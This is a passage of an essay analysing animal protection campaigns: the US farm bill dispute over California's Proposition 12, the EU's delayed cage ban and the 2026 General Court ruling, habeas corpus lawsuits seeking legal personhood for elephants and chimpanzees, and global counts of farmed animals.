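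On 6 August Boozman's committee rejected the whole farm bill by 11 votes to 10. The parties had split over food stamps, as Roll Call's *Farm bill rejected in partisan split over food stamp cost-sharing* (2026) explains, and not over the pork provision, which wasn't in the text. The pork council used the defeat to renew its call for action against Proposition 12, according to Southeast AgNET's *NPPC Expresses Disappointment in Farm Bill Failing to Pass* (2026). On 16 September the committee approved the bill, still without the pork provision, by 12 votes to 11. Zaks (2026), in *After Tense Markup, Farm Bill’s True Test Awaits on the Senate Floor*, called the party-line vote only a beginning.

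Accounts of what happened next conflict. On 30 November Moynihan (2026), in *‘If the wrong bill passes, I could lose my market’*, reported that the two chambers were still divided over California's pork rules, with less than three weeks left to pass a bill. Humane World for Animals then announced in *Major victory* that the Save Our Bacon Act "has been defeated". On 6 December the leaders of the House and Senate agriculture committees unveiled a compromise farm bill. Higham (2026), in *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal*, reported that Republicans had conceded a two-year delay before states must pay part of the cost of food stamps.

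The announcement of victory was premature, because as of 7 December Congress had not passed a final farm bill, with or without the provision. The announcement will probably prove correct for this Congress, though. The provision never got into the Senate's bill, Republicans needed Democratic votes there, and Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. Proposition 12 stays in force unless Congress acts, so delay helps the pigs. The 60-vote rule now helps the animals' side block changes, just as the three-quarters rule protects the whaling moratorium. But the pork industry can try again with every farm bill, and one success would undo gains that campaigners made state by state over two decades.

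### Farmers who had already paid

Joe Maxwell, a fourth-generation pig farmer and former lieutenant governor of Missouri, co-founded Farm Action, a group that opposes the Save Our Bacon provision. Moynihan reports that Maxwell gets about 5 per cent more for the pigs he sells in California than elsewhere. If Congress overrode Proposition 12, shops in California could go back to buying cheaper pork from crated sows, and he would probably lose the premium.

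Before a law like this takes effect, nearly every producer has a reason to fight it, because compliance means rebuilding barns or keeping fewer sows in them. Farmers who have done the work can't get the money back, and repeal would expose them to competitors who never spent it, so they can end up defending a law they once opposed. Mike Schultz, founder of the Kansas Cattlemen's Association, praised Boozman for recognising the "substantial investments producers have already made", according to the Organization for Competitive Markets' *Farmers Applaud Senate Ag Committee Chairman Boozman*. *The Save Our Bacon Act Won't Save American Farms* (Pesek, 2026) describes independent farmers around the country speaking out against the bill.

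Some large companies have also changed their position on Proposition 12, or at least changed their barns to comply with it. The Center for a Humane Economy lists Clemens Food Group and Iowa Select Farms among the producers that oppose overturning the law. It adds that Tyson and Seaboard, which had supported overturning it, now supply California. The industry can therefore no longer tell Congress that all pig farmers want the law gone, which matters to senators from farm states who would find it easy to ignore an animal charity. The ASPCA (2026), an animal charity, cited the farmers' investments in its own case against the House bill, accusing Congress of "betraying thousands of higher-welfare farmers".

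In the same fact sheet, the Center seeks a different set of allies by warning that repeal would benefit Smithfield Foods, which has a Chinese parent company and accounts for a quarter of American pig production. Smithfield is Chinese-owned, but that has nothing to do with whether a sow can turn around, and an American company that uses crates would benefit just as much.

Nobody has measured how many votes the farmers changed. Boozman's explanation was about Democrats, most of whom would probably have opposed the provision without the farmers. The farmers' support probably mattered more to Republicans like Marshall, who come from states where animal campaigners have little influence.

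Farmers like Maxwell have good reason to defend Proposition 12 in California, but less reason to help campaigners extend it to the rest of the country. Maxwell earns his premium because most American pork still comes from farms that don't meet California's standard. If every state adopted that standard, the premium would probably disappear.

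## The European campaign to end caged farming

Citizens of the European Union can ask for a ban on cages but, unlike California's voters, cannot pass one themselves. About 1.4 million of them asked for one, and in 2021 the European Commission, which drafts the EU's laws, promised to propose a ban by the end of 2023. It had not done so by 6 December 2026. That November, a court ruled that the Commission had broken EU law by failing to set a new date, but did not order it to propose a ban.

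### The directive of 1999

The EU had phased out the barren battery cage, which many American egg farms still use, before the campaign began. Its member states agreed to the ban in 1999. From 2003 farmers could install only "enriched" cages, and from 2012 they had to stop using barren ones. An enriched cage has a nest, a perch and some litter to scratch in. Each hen gets about 116 square inches, compared with 67 in a standard American cage.

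Farmers had twelve years to prepare, but many were still not ready. In January 2012 the Commission opened legal proceedings against 13 of the 27 member states for letting farms keep using barren cages. Most soon complied, but the Commission sued Italy and Greece, and the EU's highest court ruled against both in 2014.

### What a million signatures can do

The European citizens' initiative has existed since 2012. At least seven citizens from seven countries register a request. They then have a year to collect a million signatures, including a minimum number in each of at least seven countries. End the Cage Age was only the sixth of 76 registered initiatives to succeed, according to The Brussels Times' *Civil society against the Commission*.

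Organisers of a successful European citizens' initiative get a hearing and an answer, but the Commission is free to refuse their request. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/788 on the European citizens’ initiative* (2019) defines an initiative as "inviting the Commission" to propose a law. According to a summary from the European Parliament, the Commission must publish within six months what it intends to do, if anything, and its reasons, along with a timeline if it intends to act.

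Campaigners need the Commission because it alone can propose most EU laws. The elected European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers vote, must then both approve a proposal. In the Council, four or more governments representing over 35 per cent of the EU's population can block it.

End the Cage Age collected nearly four times as many signatures as Proposition 12 needed to reach the ballot, but the signatures entitled the campaign only to a reasoned reply.

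### The promise of June 2021

The charity Compassion in World Farming launched the End the Cage Age petition in 2018, and more than 170 organisations have supported it, according to Økologisk Nu's *Animal lovers rejoice after “historic victory”* (2026). The petition asked for a ban on cages for hens, rabbits, quail, ducks, geese and the breeding birds that supply egg and meat farms with chicks. It also covered the crates in which sows give birth and individual calf pens. The organisers estimated that 300 million animals in the EU lived in cages.

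Campaigners handed in 1,397,113 signatures calling for an end to caged farming in October 2020, according to the European Commission's page *End the Cage Age*. In June 2021, the European Parliament backed the request by 558 votes to 37.

The European Commission answered on 30 June 2021 in its *Communication on the European Citizens' Initiative (ECI) "End the Cage Age"* (2021). It intended to "phase out and finally prohibit" cages for every animal on the list, and to propose the law by the last quarter of 2023. In The Good Lobby's *Court hearing puts EU participatory democracy on trial* (2026), Alberto Alemanno, a professor whose organisation later supported the campaigners in court, calls this the only initiative to win a full commitment.

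Austria and Luxembourg had already banned enriched cages, and Germany, Czechia and Slovakia had set dates for doing so. The organisers wanted the European ban to take effect in 2027, but the Commission agreed only to study whether that was feasible. The length of the phase-out would depend on scientific advice and on an assessment of animal welfare, farmers' needs, trade and the environment. Even if the Commission had made its proposal on time, hens could have remained in cages for many more years.

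### Why the proposal did not come

The European Food Safety Authority, the Commission's main adviser on the subject, published the scientific opinions the Commission had asked for on all the species in 2022 and 2023, as planned. When the case reached court in March 2026, the Commission told The Brussels Times that it was making sure the change would be sustainable for farmers and would not endanger food supplies. According to the newspaper, it did not claim to need more research.

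Food prices were an obvious worry in 2023, having risen by nearly a fifth across the EU in the year to March. That October, the European Commission left the cage ban out of its work programme for 2024. The Commission still worries about prices, and warns in its *EU strategy on livestock* (2026) that shoppers end up paying for higher standards when farmers and the rest of the supply chain can't absorb the cost.

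That worry looks exaggerated given the available estimates, at least for eggs. Studies commissioned by farmers' organisations and cited in the strategy put the investment needed at €2.6 billion for egg farms and €6.7 billion for pig farms. Spread over 15 years, this comes to less than a fifth of a cent per egg and two cents per kilogram of pork. Those figures cover only the investment. A leaked Commission draft from November 2026 estimates that production costs would rise by about 0.3 cents per egg, raising shop prices by about 0.5%, according to FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026).

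Shoppers would hardly notice such an increase, but a farmer has to find the money for a new barn before selling any eggs from it. IEEP's *Phasing out cages in the laying hen sector*, a report from an environmental policy institute, identifies cost as farmers' main concern. They also worry about cheap imports, and few have the long-term contracts with retailers that would make it safe to borrow.

Most of the farm protests often blamed for the missed deadline came too late to have caused it. Farmers blocked roads with tractors in Germany, France and Belgium in the winter of 2023–24, after the Commission had left the ban out of its plans. The protests may well explain why the Commission set no new date. On 5 February 2024 it wrote to the organisers that it still intended to act, without saying when. The next day its president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced that she would withdraw a proposed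 law to halve pesticide use, which farmers had opposed.

Campaigners also blame lobbying. The European's *How the EU abandoned its cage ban promise* (2026) describes a record of "delay, access and retreat" and highlights recommendations from European Livestock Voice, an industry group. In March 2026, its writers were still requesting documents from the relevant meetings. They had evidence that the industry had access to officials, but much less evidence that this access changed the decision.

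### Delay without a refusal

The Commission never said it had changed its mind. In March 2025 Olivér Várhelyi, the new commissioner for animal welfare, renewed the promise but spoke of a "sector-by-sector approach", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission commits to presenting proposals by 2026*. That September the Commission opened another public consultation and planned a first proposal for the end of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches public consultation on revision of on-farm animal welfare rules*. Yet it left the reform out of its work programmes for 2026 and 2027.

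The delay gave campaigners only a missed deadline to criticize, whereas a refusal would have given them a decision with published reasons they could try to rebut. Some campaigners complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission responded to the European Citizens' Initiative* (2024) closed the inquiry after five months, concluding that no further inquiries were justified. Meanwhile, cages stayed legal, and Stella Kyriakides, the commissioner responsible for animal welfare when the Commission made the promise, left office.

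The Commission's promise also narrowed, from every species in the petition in 2021 to a "progressive follow-up" by July 2026 in sectors where it considered the change feasible. If farmers get a fixed number of years to convert, each year of delay in passing the law also keeps animals in cages a year longer. Delay in the EU therefore helps farmers who use cages, which existing law allows, whereas delay in Congress protects Proposition 12.

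It is hard to tell whether anyone at the Commission meant to stop the ban this way. Some caution was reasonable, because a proposal that national ministers rejected would not have freed any hens. Conditions also kept improving without a new EU law. About half of the EU's laying hens lived in cages in 2018, but only 34.5 per cent did in 2025, after several countries had passed their own bans and many supermarkets had stopped selling eggs from caged hens. As a result, fewer farmers now have reason to oppose a ban.

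### The ruling of 25 November 2026

In March 2024 the citizens' committee, the small group formally behind the initiative, sued the Commission in the General Court, the EU's second-highest court. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 16 March 2024* (2024), the committee asked the judges to declare that the Commission had broken the law by not adopting a new timeline, and to overturn the Commission's refusal to show it the file on the initiative. The Commission replied that its original timeline was indicative and not binding.

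The General Court of the European Union agreed with the committee about the timeline. In *European citizens’ initiative ‘End the Cage Age’* (2026), the court explains that the Commission's duty to provide a timeline has no time limit and continues for as long as the Commission intends to act. If the first date passes, the Commission has to amend its answer and give a new date. Otherwise citizens can't take an informed part in the debate, and the European Parliament can't assess whether the Commission is doing what it announced.

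The committee lost its claim to see the file. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights lets people see their own files, but the judges held that this right does not cover the preparation of general laws. Apelblat (2026), in *EU court rules Commission broke its promise to 'End the Cage Age'*, thinks the committee would probably have won if it had relied on the EU's separate rules on public access to documents. The case has so far revealed little about the industry's influence.

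The Commission's duty under the ruling lasts only while it intends to act, so it could escape the duty by announcing that it no longer does. The ruling is therefore weaker than Olga Kikou, a campaigner and substitute representative of the committee, suggested when she told Apelblat that the Court had made it clear that "a promise made to citizens is not optional". Gabriela Kubíková similarly notes in The European Institute for Animal Law & Policy's *EU Court Orders European Commission to Clarify Its Intentions on Cage-Free Reform* (2026) that the judges want a clear statement of intentions and have not ordered a ban. The Commission can also appeal on points of law until about early February 2027.

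The European Institute for Animal Law & Policy warns that the ruling could have a "chilling effect" on future promises. If a dated commitment can expose the Commission to a lawsuit, its lawyers may advise it not to make one. For example, the Commission could reply to the next successful initiative that it will "consider" the matter, then argue that it never formed an intention and so doesn't have to give a timeline.

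This is a real risk, but the Commission rarely made such promises before the ruling either. According to Alemanno, it has fully accepted only one initiative since 2012. A vague answer is also politically damaging, since the Commission must still explain itself to more than a million people who signed. The ruling makes it harder for the Commission to stay silent on End the Cage Age, where it has already stated its intention several times.

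### The plans in December 2026

The July 2026 livestock strategy, which has no legal force, kept the end of 2026 as the date for a first proposal and set out which animals would come first.

| Animals | What EU law allows now | Commission's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Laying hens | Enriched cages | Proposal by the end of 2026 |
| Sows | Crates or stalls from a week before giving birth until four weeks after insemination | Proposal by mid-2027 |
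| Calves | Individual pens up to the age of eight weeks | No date |
| Rabbits, ducks, geese and quail | Cages, with no rules specific to these species | No date |

The first proposal will also cover chickens raised for meat. When the commissioners presented the strategy, Várhelyi said their main objective was to follow up on End the Cage Age, but added that "Farmers need time to adapt" (Fitto, Hansen and Várhelyi, *Remarks on the Livestock Strategy and Protein Action Plan*, 2026). They did not say how much time, and the strategy proposed no transition periods, according to the British Agriculture Bureau's *EU publishes livestock strategy*.

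Under the draft that leaked in November, new or refurbished egg farms would have to be cage-free within a year of the law taking effect, but existing ones would get 12 years. If the law took effect in 2028, some hens would still be in cages in 2040, eight years after the deadline Britain is planning. Agroinformacion's *Se filtra la propuesta para prohibir las jaulas para gallinas* (2026) reports that the Spanish members of the coalition called the plan historic but unambitious.

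Farmers got 12 years to comply with the 1999 directive, when most of the EU's hens were in barren cages. Almost two-thirds are now out of cages, so it's hard to see why the rest of the industry needs as long. Some farmers bought enriched cages to meet the 2012 deadline and may resent having to replace them. But if those cages last 15 years, as the farmers' own studies assumed for new equipment, their owners will have written them off by 2027. Farmers who bought cages more recently have a better case for extra time or compensation.

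The draft would also apply comparable welfare rules to imported poultry products, so that egg farmers who give up cages aren't undercut by caged eggs from abroad. Farmers who want this protection could become allies of the campaign, though for different reasons than the advocates. The EU would have to write the import rules to comply with world trade law.

Another part of the draft would end the routine killing of male chicks, which don't lay eggs and grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat. EU hatcheries kill about 330 million a year. Most hatcheries would have five years to switch, mainly to technology that identifies an embryo's sex before hatching, and those that export chicks would have ten.

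FarmingUK reported that the Commission was expected to present the formal proposal on 9 December. Commission departments could still change the text before then, and the European Parliament and the Council could later lengthen the transition or weaken the ban.

The pig proposal will probably meet more resistance. According to estimates in the livestock strategy, converting pig farms would cost more than twice as much as converting egg farms, and Kikou says over 90 per cent of sows in the EU give birth in cages. If egg producers get 12 years to convert even though most of their industry has already changed, pig farmers are likely to ask for longer.

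## Lawsuits that ask courts to treat animals as legal persons

Cruelty laws, catch limits and cage bans restrict what people may do to animals, but only people can enforce them. Some lawyers have gone further and asked courts to treat animals as *legal persons*, entities that can hold legal rights. American courts have so far rejected every such request. Courts in Argentina and Ecuador have been more willing, and New Zealand's parliament has made a river a legal person.

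### Standing, personhood and guardians

Suppose a man throws a stone that breaks a six-year-old girl's arm, and another that breaks her dog's leg. The girl is a legal person, so she can sue him, although an adult has to run the case for her. The court will consider her pain as well as her medical bills, and any money it awards belongs to her. The dog is property, so her parents can sue over the vet's bill, and they can keep the money or drop the case. If the man owns the dog, nobody can sue him for its sake. A prosecutor may charge him with cruelty but doesn't have to. A neighbour who saw it happen has no legal standing to sue, because the neighbour has lost nothing.

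Christopher Stone, a law professor at the University of Southern California, thought rivers and forests were in much the same position as the dog. In *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972), he pointed out that a landowner downstream of a polluter can sue, but the court weighs only the landowner's losses, and the landowner can accept a payment and let the pollution continue. Stone argued that a thing has rights only if someone can sue in its name, the court counts the harm to it, and the remedy benefits it. He proposed that courts appoint guardians for natural objects, as they already did for people who could no longer manage their own affairs. A stream's guardian could sue the polluter and spend the damages on cleaning the water.

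Stone hurried the article into print to influence *Sierra Club v. Morton*, a Supreme Court case about Disney's plan to build a ski resort in Mineral King, a valley in California. The Court ruled four to three that the Sierra Club, a conservation group, could not sue without showing that the resort would harm its own members. Justice William Douglas cited Stone in his dissent and said the valley itself should have been the plaintiff. The Sierra Club then amended its complaint to say that its members used the valley. Disney never built the resort, and in 1978 Congress added Mineral King to a national park.

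### Happy the elephant

The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American legal campaign group, has relied on the writ of habeas corpus, a court order that requires a jailer to justify holding a prisoner. Anyone can seek the writ on a prisoner's behalf, and it works against private captors as well as governments. Courts have used it to free people whom the law treated as property. In 1772 the English judge Lord Mansfield freed James Somerset, whose owner had confined him on a ship bound for Jamaica. In 1860 New York's highest court upheld the release of eight enslaved people whom a slaveholder had brought through the state on her way from Virginia to Texas.

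In 2018 the group petitioned a court to move Happy, an Asian elephant at the Bronx Zoo in New York, to a sanctuary. In a 2005 experiment, she had looked in a mirror and touched a mark on her own head, a common test of self-recognition. She lived apart from the zoo's only other elephant because the two didn't get along. The group argued that elephants are self-aware and make their own choices, and that such an animal has a right to bodily liberty. It did not accuse the zoo of cruelty or of breaking any welfare rule. The zoo's chief vet replied that Happy was healthy and that leaving her home of four decades would put her at risk.

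The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, ruled against Happy the elephant on 14 June 2022, by a vote of five to two according to *Happy the elephant loses legal bid for human rights* (King, 2022). In *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny* (2022), Chief Judge Janet DiFiore wrote for the majority that habeas corpus protects humans "because they are humans", so Happy's intelligence made no difference. She added that the writ normally sets a prisoner free, whereas the Nonhuman Rights Project wanted to move Happy from one enclosure to another.

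The majority also worried that if Happy won, farmers, laboratories and pet owners might have to defend themselves in court. Pigs and chickens live in much tighter confinement than Happy did, and the judges saw no clear rule that would cover elephants but not farm animals. They thought the legislature should decide whether to make such a change.

Judge Rowan Wilson, who became chief judge the next year, wrote one of the two dissents. He began with Ota Benga, a Mbuti man from central Africa whom the same zoo had displayed in its monkey house in 1906. Wilson wrote that nobody claimed Happy was human, but that judges had used habeas corpus to free slaves, wives and children at times when the law gave them few rights or none. He reasoned that captivity could therefore be legal and still unjust. He wanted courts to weigh what liberty was worth to Happy against what her captivity was worth to the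 zoo and the public. He thought a ruling for Happy could be limited, just as Somerset's case had freed one man without abolishing slavery.

The majority called the comparison with enslaved people and abused women and children "odious". Both dissenters answered that they were comparing uses of the writ, not the captives. Judge Jenny Rivera would have gone further than Wilson and ordered Happy's transfer. She also accused the majority of circular reasoning for saying that humans have a right to liberty because the law recognises that right in humans.

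Rivera was right about the circular reasoning, but the worry about consequences doesn't depend on it. Wilson's test gives judges little help in deciding which animals qualify, and the majority complained that he made clear only that elephants do and ants don't. Still, courts often decide an easy case before they know how to decide the hard ones. A ruling for Happy could threaten farming, but that isn't a reason to think she had no claim.

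### Rulings since 2022

The next state supreme court to hear such a case was Colorado's. In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025), it ruled six to none against five elderly African elephants at a zoo in Colorado Springs. The judges relied mainly on the state's habeas corpus statute, which covers "any person". They thought legislators would have said so if they had meant to include elephants.

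The trial judge in Colorado assumed for the sake of argument that the elephants would be better off in a sanctuary, but still dismissed the case. The judge also held that the group had not shown it was better placed than the zoo to speak for them. Any system of guardians would face the same difficulty, because an elephant can't choose between two parties that both claim to know what is good for her.

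In Michigan, the group sought the release of seven chimpanzees from a private zoo. The state's Court of Appeals refused in October 2025, saying that an exception for intelligent animals would have "no natural stopping point", according to Michigan Advance's *Michigan Supreme Court declines to hear habeas corpus case for chimpanzees* (2026). The Michigan Supreme Court declined to take the case on 17 July 2026 in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC* (2026). One justice, Elizabeth Welch, dissented. She retold the story of Bruno, a caged laboratory chimpanzee who had learned some sign language and who signed "key out" when a visiting researcher asked his name.

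A Pennsylvania appeals court was much blunter in October 2026. In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Zoological Society of Pittsburgh* (2026), Judge Kunselman wrote that the Pittsburgh Zoo's five elephants were chattels, or movable property, and that chattels have no right to the writ of habeas corpus. This argument is weak, since enslaved people were chattels too when judges used the writ to free them. The court also adopted the trial judge's view that habeas corpus covers only humans, which avoids this problem because enslaved people were human.

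The Nonhuman Rights Project could still get its first win from Hawaii's Supreme Court, in a case about Mari and Vaigai, two elephants who share 1.5 acres at the Honolulu Zoo. A lower court ruled in January 2026 that elephants are not "persons" under the state's habeas statute, and two of its three judges suggested asking the legislature to change the law (Hiraoka, 2026, *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. City and County of Honolulu*). The Supreme Court heard the case on 9 November in a school theatre, with about 500 pupils watching (Angarone, 2026, *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Weighs Who Should Be Freed From Captivity*). Eugene Fahey, a former judge of New York's highest court, supports the elephants in *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Honorable Eugene M. Fahey* (2026).

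The court had not announced a decision by early December. A win would entitle the two elephants to a hearing about their captivity, and the ruling would probably apply only to them, according to Honolulu Civil Beat's *Should Animals Have Human Rights* (2026).

### Infants, companies and legal duties

Several courts have argued that animals can't hold rights because they can't bear duties. An elephant can't promise to obey the law or be held responsible for breaking it. DiFiore wrote that legal personhood is often connected with the capacity to accept such duties, and that humans, unlike animals, have this capacity.

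But a newborn baby has no legal duties either, and she can inherit a house or sue through a guardian. One reply is that she will grow up to have duties, but some children never will, because of severe brain damage for example, and they keep their rights for life. Another reply is that humans as a group can bear duties, so every human gets the rights. This seems to rest on the idea of a social contract, in which people give up some freedom in return for protection. Wilson objected that no social contract theory lets some members of a species bind the others without their consent. Welch pointed out that the duties argument, taken seriously, would deny habeas corpus to anyone too young or too ill to make decisions. She also cited scholars who note that John Locke, a founder of the theory, thought people had rights before any society existed to impose duties on them.

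A company cannot think or feel, yet it can own land, sue and claim some constitutional rights. Unlike a baby, it has duties, such as paying taxes and keeping contracts. But it can perform them only through humans, and in principle an elephant could do the same. For example, a trustee could take out insurance to pay for any fence she broke. The New York majority answered that companies are merely a device through which humans act, and that they can't use habeas corpus anyway because nobody can imprison a company. This rules out companies as a precedent for habeas corpus, but it doesn't explain why the law can create a person for the convenience of shareholders and not to protect an elephant.

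The law already recognizes persons who have no duties and persons who aren't human. A court could still say that all humans are persons, along with anything else the legislature chooses to add, which is roughly the position in Colorado. Under that rule, no human's liberty depends on passing an intelligence test, but recognizing elephants as persons would not make any human take one. The better argument for the courts' refusal is that elected legislators should decide what else counts as a person.

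### Suing over a human's own injury

Advocates can also get into court by claiming that an animal's treatment has injured them personally. In 1985 Congress told the Department of Agriculture to make zoos, dealers and laboratories protect their primates' psychological well-being. The department let each facility write its own plan. Marc Jurnove, who had spent most of his adult life working for relief and rescue organisations, later visited a game farm on Long Island and found primates caged alone and squirrel monkeys living next to bears that frightened them. He joined the Animal Legal Defense Fund, a campaign group, in suing the department for allowing such conditions.

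In *Animal Legal Defense Fund, Inc. v. Glickman*, three judges of the D.C. Circuit first ruled that none of the plaintiffs had standing. In 1998 the full court disagreed, holding that Jurnove, who visited the animals regularly, had suffered an injury to his own "aesthetic interest" when he saw them in inhumane conditions. That ruling let him argue his case, but two years later the D.C. Circuit upheld the department's regulations, so the suit did not help the monkeys.

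This route resembles the citizen suits that enforce the Endangered Species Act, and it is much easier than persuading a judge that a monkey is a legal person. But it requires someone who sees the animal and is upset by its treatment. Zoo visitors can fill that role, but hardly anyone visits laboratory monkeys or hens kept in sheds of 50,000, and these animals have the fewest other protections.

### Cecilia, Estrellita and the Whanganui River

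In November 2016 Judge María Alejandra Mauricio of Mendoza, Argentina, granted habeas corpus to Cecilia, a chimpanzee who had lived alone in a concrete enclosure at the city's zoo since her two companions died. The judge declared her a "non-human legal person" and ordered her transfer to a sanctuary in Brazil, where she arrived in April 2017. Happy's lawyers wanted the same outcome for their client. The Mendoza zoo had closed to the public earlier in 2016, after many of its animals died, and had much less reason than the Bronx Zoo to fight to keep her, which probably helped Cecilia's case. The order did not free Argentina's other captive apes.

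Ecuador's highest court established a much broader principle in a case about a woolly monkey named Estrellita. She had lived for 18 years with a librarian named Ana Beatriz Burbano, who kept her illegally. Officials seized the monkey in 2019 and took her to a zoo, where she died within a month. Burbano, unaware that Estrellita had died, filed for habeas corpus to get her back.

In January 2022 Ecuador's Constitutional Court ruled that individual wild animals hold rights under the country's constitution, which has recognised rights of nature since 2008. It found that Estrellita's rights were violated when she was taken from the wild and again when officials seized her without considering her needs. The court ordered the environment ministry to write rules for such seizures and told the national ombudsman to draft an animal rights law. But it accepted that people could go on eating animals,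 so the ruling did not threaten farming in the way New York's judges had feared.

The Whanganui River in New Zealand comes closest to what Stone had in mind. The Māori tribes along it had protested the government's control of the river for more than a century. In 2017 parliament settled their claims with a law that made the river a legal person, Te Awa Tupua, with rights, duties and liabilities. Two guardians act in its name, one nominated by the Whanganui tribes and one by the government. The settlement included NZ$80 million for the tribes and a NZ$30 million fund for the river's health.

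The river's new status as a legal person changed less than one might expect. Officials now have to consider that status when they make decisions about the river, and the guardians can speak for it in those decisions and in court. But the law did not affect private property or existing permits, and it did not give the river ownership of its water. A hydroelectric scheme still diverts part of the river's headwaters.

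### Protection and enforceable rights

Wilson thought animals already had many rights. Federal law forbids killing bald eagles, so in his view an eagle has a right not to be killed by people. Lawyers sometimes use the word this way, treating every duty as implying that someone has a corresponding right. But if someone shoots an eagle and the prosecutor doesn't pursue the case, nobody can sue in the eagle's name, so the law protects eagles only when officials choose to enforce it.

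If someone has an enforceable right, a court has to hear their claim even if officials would rather ignore it, and has to consider the harm to them. Happy needed a right of this kind because her zoo was obeying the rules, so more cruelty inspectors would not have helped her.

Laws that protect animals without giving them rights can do more good than personhood lawsuits. Proposition 12 doesn't allow hens to sue, but it has given far more animals extra room than all the personhood cases together. Voters could also approve it without deciding whether a hen is a legal person, whereas every judge in a habeas case has to consider what a ruling might mean for other species.

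Animals with rights would still need advocates. An adult can replace a lawyer she dislikes, but an elephant can't replace a lazy or mistaken guardian, or even complain about one. Burbano, who went to court for Estrellita, wanted her returned to the house where Burbano had kept her illegally. New Zealand reduced the risk of poor representation by having two parties each nominate a guardian.

A legislature can also take back a right it has created. New Zealand's parliament could repeal the Whanganui River's status as a legal person by an ordinary vote, but that would break a settlement with the Whanganui tribes, who can vote, sue and protest.

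## What the six cases share and what limited their reach

Advocates did best when protection required little sacrifice from the people who had to approve it, and when the law gave advocates a way to force a decision. They won much less from large industries. People kill more than 200 billion farmed animals a year for food, and bans on cages and crates cover fewer than one in a hundred of them.

### The six cases compared

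| Case | Who cared | Cost to the powerful | Allies with other motives | Legal lever | Enforcement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British cruelty laws | Religious and legal reformers, about 30 MPs | Low | Magistrates and employers who wanted order | Act of Parliament | A charity's inspectors | Lasting laws that spared field sports |
| Whaling moratorium | Campaign groups, 25 governments | Low for most members | American fishing companies | Three-quarters vote | Threat of American sanctions | Far fewer whales killed, three countries still hunting |
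| Parks and endangered species | Conservationists, nearly all of Congress in 1973 | Low on remote land, high near big projects | Railways, hunters | Reserved land, species listings | Rangers, citizens' lawsuits | Few listed species extinct, law under attack |
| Proposition 12 | Animal charities, over 60% of California's voters | Moderate, mostly for farmers elsewhere | Farmers who had already converted | Ballot measure, sales ban | Certified barns | In force |
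| EU cage campaign | 170 groups, 1.4 million signatories | Low per egg, high per farm | Farmers who want import rules | Petition | A court can demand a new timeline | No ban yet |
| Personhood lawsuits | A few lawyers and judges | Possibly very high | Almost none | Habeas corpus | Court orders | No wins in the US, a few abroad |

Having more supporters did not reliably produce better results. Thirty MPs passed a law that has lasted two centuries, but the 1.4 million Europeans who signed a petition are still waiting for the law they requested. The MPs could pass a bill themselves if their opponents stayed away, and California's voters could pass one at the ballot box, but the European petitioners could only ask others to legislate.

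Cost mattered mainly when it fell on the people making the decision. Iowa's pig farmers had no vote on California's Proposition 12, and most governments that voted for the whaling moratorium had no whalers to compensate. Congress passed the Endangered Species Act almost unanimously when it seemed likely to cost little, and began making exceptions after the law blocked a dam.

Allies with other motives helped pass or defend laws but seldom had a reason to extend them. Outsiders also did much of the enforcement. A charity, a foreign government and private citizens each acted where the responsible authority could not or would not.

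### What six cases cannot prove

People remember campaigns that achieved something, so these six cases under-represent failures. Many animal protection bills have died in committee and left little record. If some of those were also cheap and had useful allies, those two features are not enough for a campaign to succeed.

Two local votes in November 2024 suggest as much. Denver voters rejected a ban on slaughterhouses, although the city had only one, and a ban on selling fur, although few local jobs depended on it. In Sonoma County, California, about 85 per cent voted against a ban on large livestock farms. Advocates were able to put all three measures directly to voters, and the two in Denver would have cost most voters very little.

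A set of successes can still show that a condition is unnecessary. Martin's Act, for example, passed without mass support. To find out what is sufficient, we would have to list every campaign in one place and period and compare the successes with the failures. Britain offers a small version of this test, because at least four bills with similar aims failed between 1800 and 1821 before Martin's passed. Protecting cattle cost about the same throughout, so cost cannot explain why Martin's bill succeeded when the earlier ones failed.

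The cases also come mostly from rich democracies, and later campaigners copied earlier ones. They amount to fewer than six independent pieces of evidence.

### How many animals the laws cover

People slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses data from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). The total rose by 1.85 per cent in a year, about twice as fast as the human population. Most were chickens. Ducks came second at 4.2 billion, more than pigs, sheep and cows combined.

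Governments record fish by weight, so counts of fish are much less certain. *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually* (Mood, Lara and colleagues, 2023) divided each country's output of each species by its typical weight at slaughter, and estimated that 124 billion farmed fish were killed in 2019, with a range of 78 to 171 billion. *Estimating global numbers of fishes caught from the wild annually* (Mood and Brooke, 2024) put the average wild catch at 1.1 to 2.2 trillion fish a year.

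Cage and crate laws mainly concern laying hens, breeding sows and calves. No one seems to have published the share of all farmed animals these laws cover, but hen numbers give a generous upper limit. Compassion in World Farming's *Egg Production* (2023) counts about 1.26 billion hens in Europe, the United States, Canada and Oceania. Even if bans covered all of these hens, although most American states have no ban, they would equal only about 1.4 per cent of the land animals killed in a year, or 0.6 per cent of land animals and farmed fish together. Sows and calves would add tens of millions, and the few other countries with bans, such as Israel and Mexico, would also add little. Worldwide, 84 per cent of commercial laying hens live in cages.

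This measure slightly understates how much the laws protect animals, because most chickens raised for meat don't live in cages anyway. They suffer more from crowding, which the EU does limit, and from breeding that makes them grow too fast. Fish have far less protection. Mood and colleagues estimate that at least 70 per cent of farmed fish have no legal protection at slaughter, and that less than 1 per cent are covered by protections written specifically for fish.

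World meat production was about 71 million tonnes in 1961. The FAO's *Food Outlook* (2025) forecast 384 million tonnes for 2025, and *Global pork production and trade set for modest growth in 2026* (3tres3, 2026) reports an FAO forecast of 391 million for 2026. Growth is slowing, but the FAO and the OECD expect meat consumption to rise 12 per cent by 2035 (3tres3, *Global meat consumption growth to slow over next decade*, 2026).

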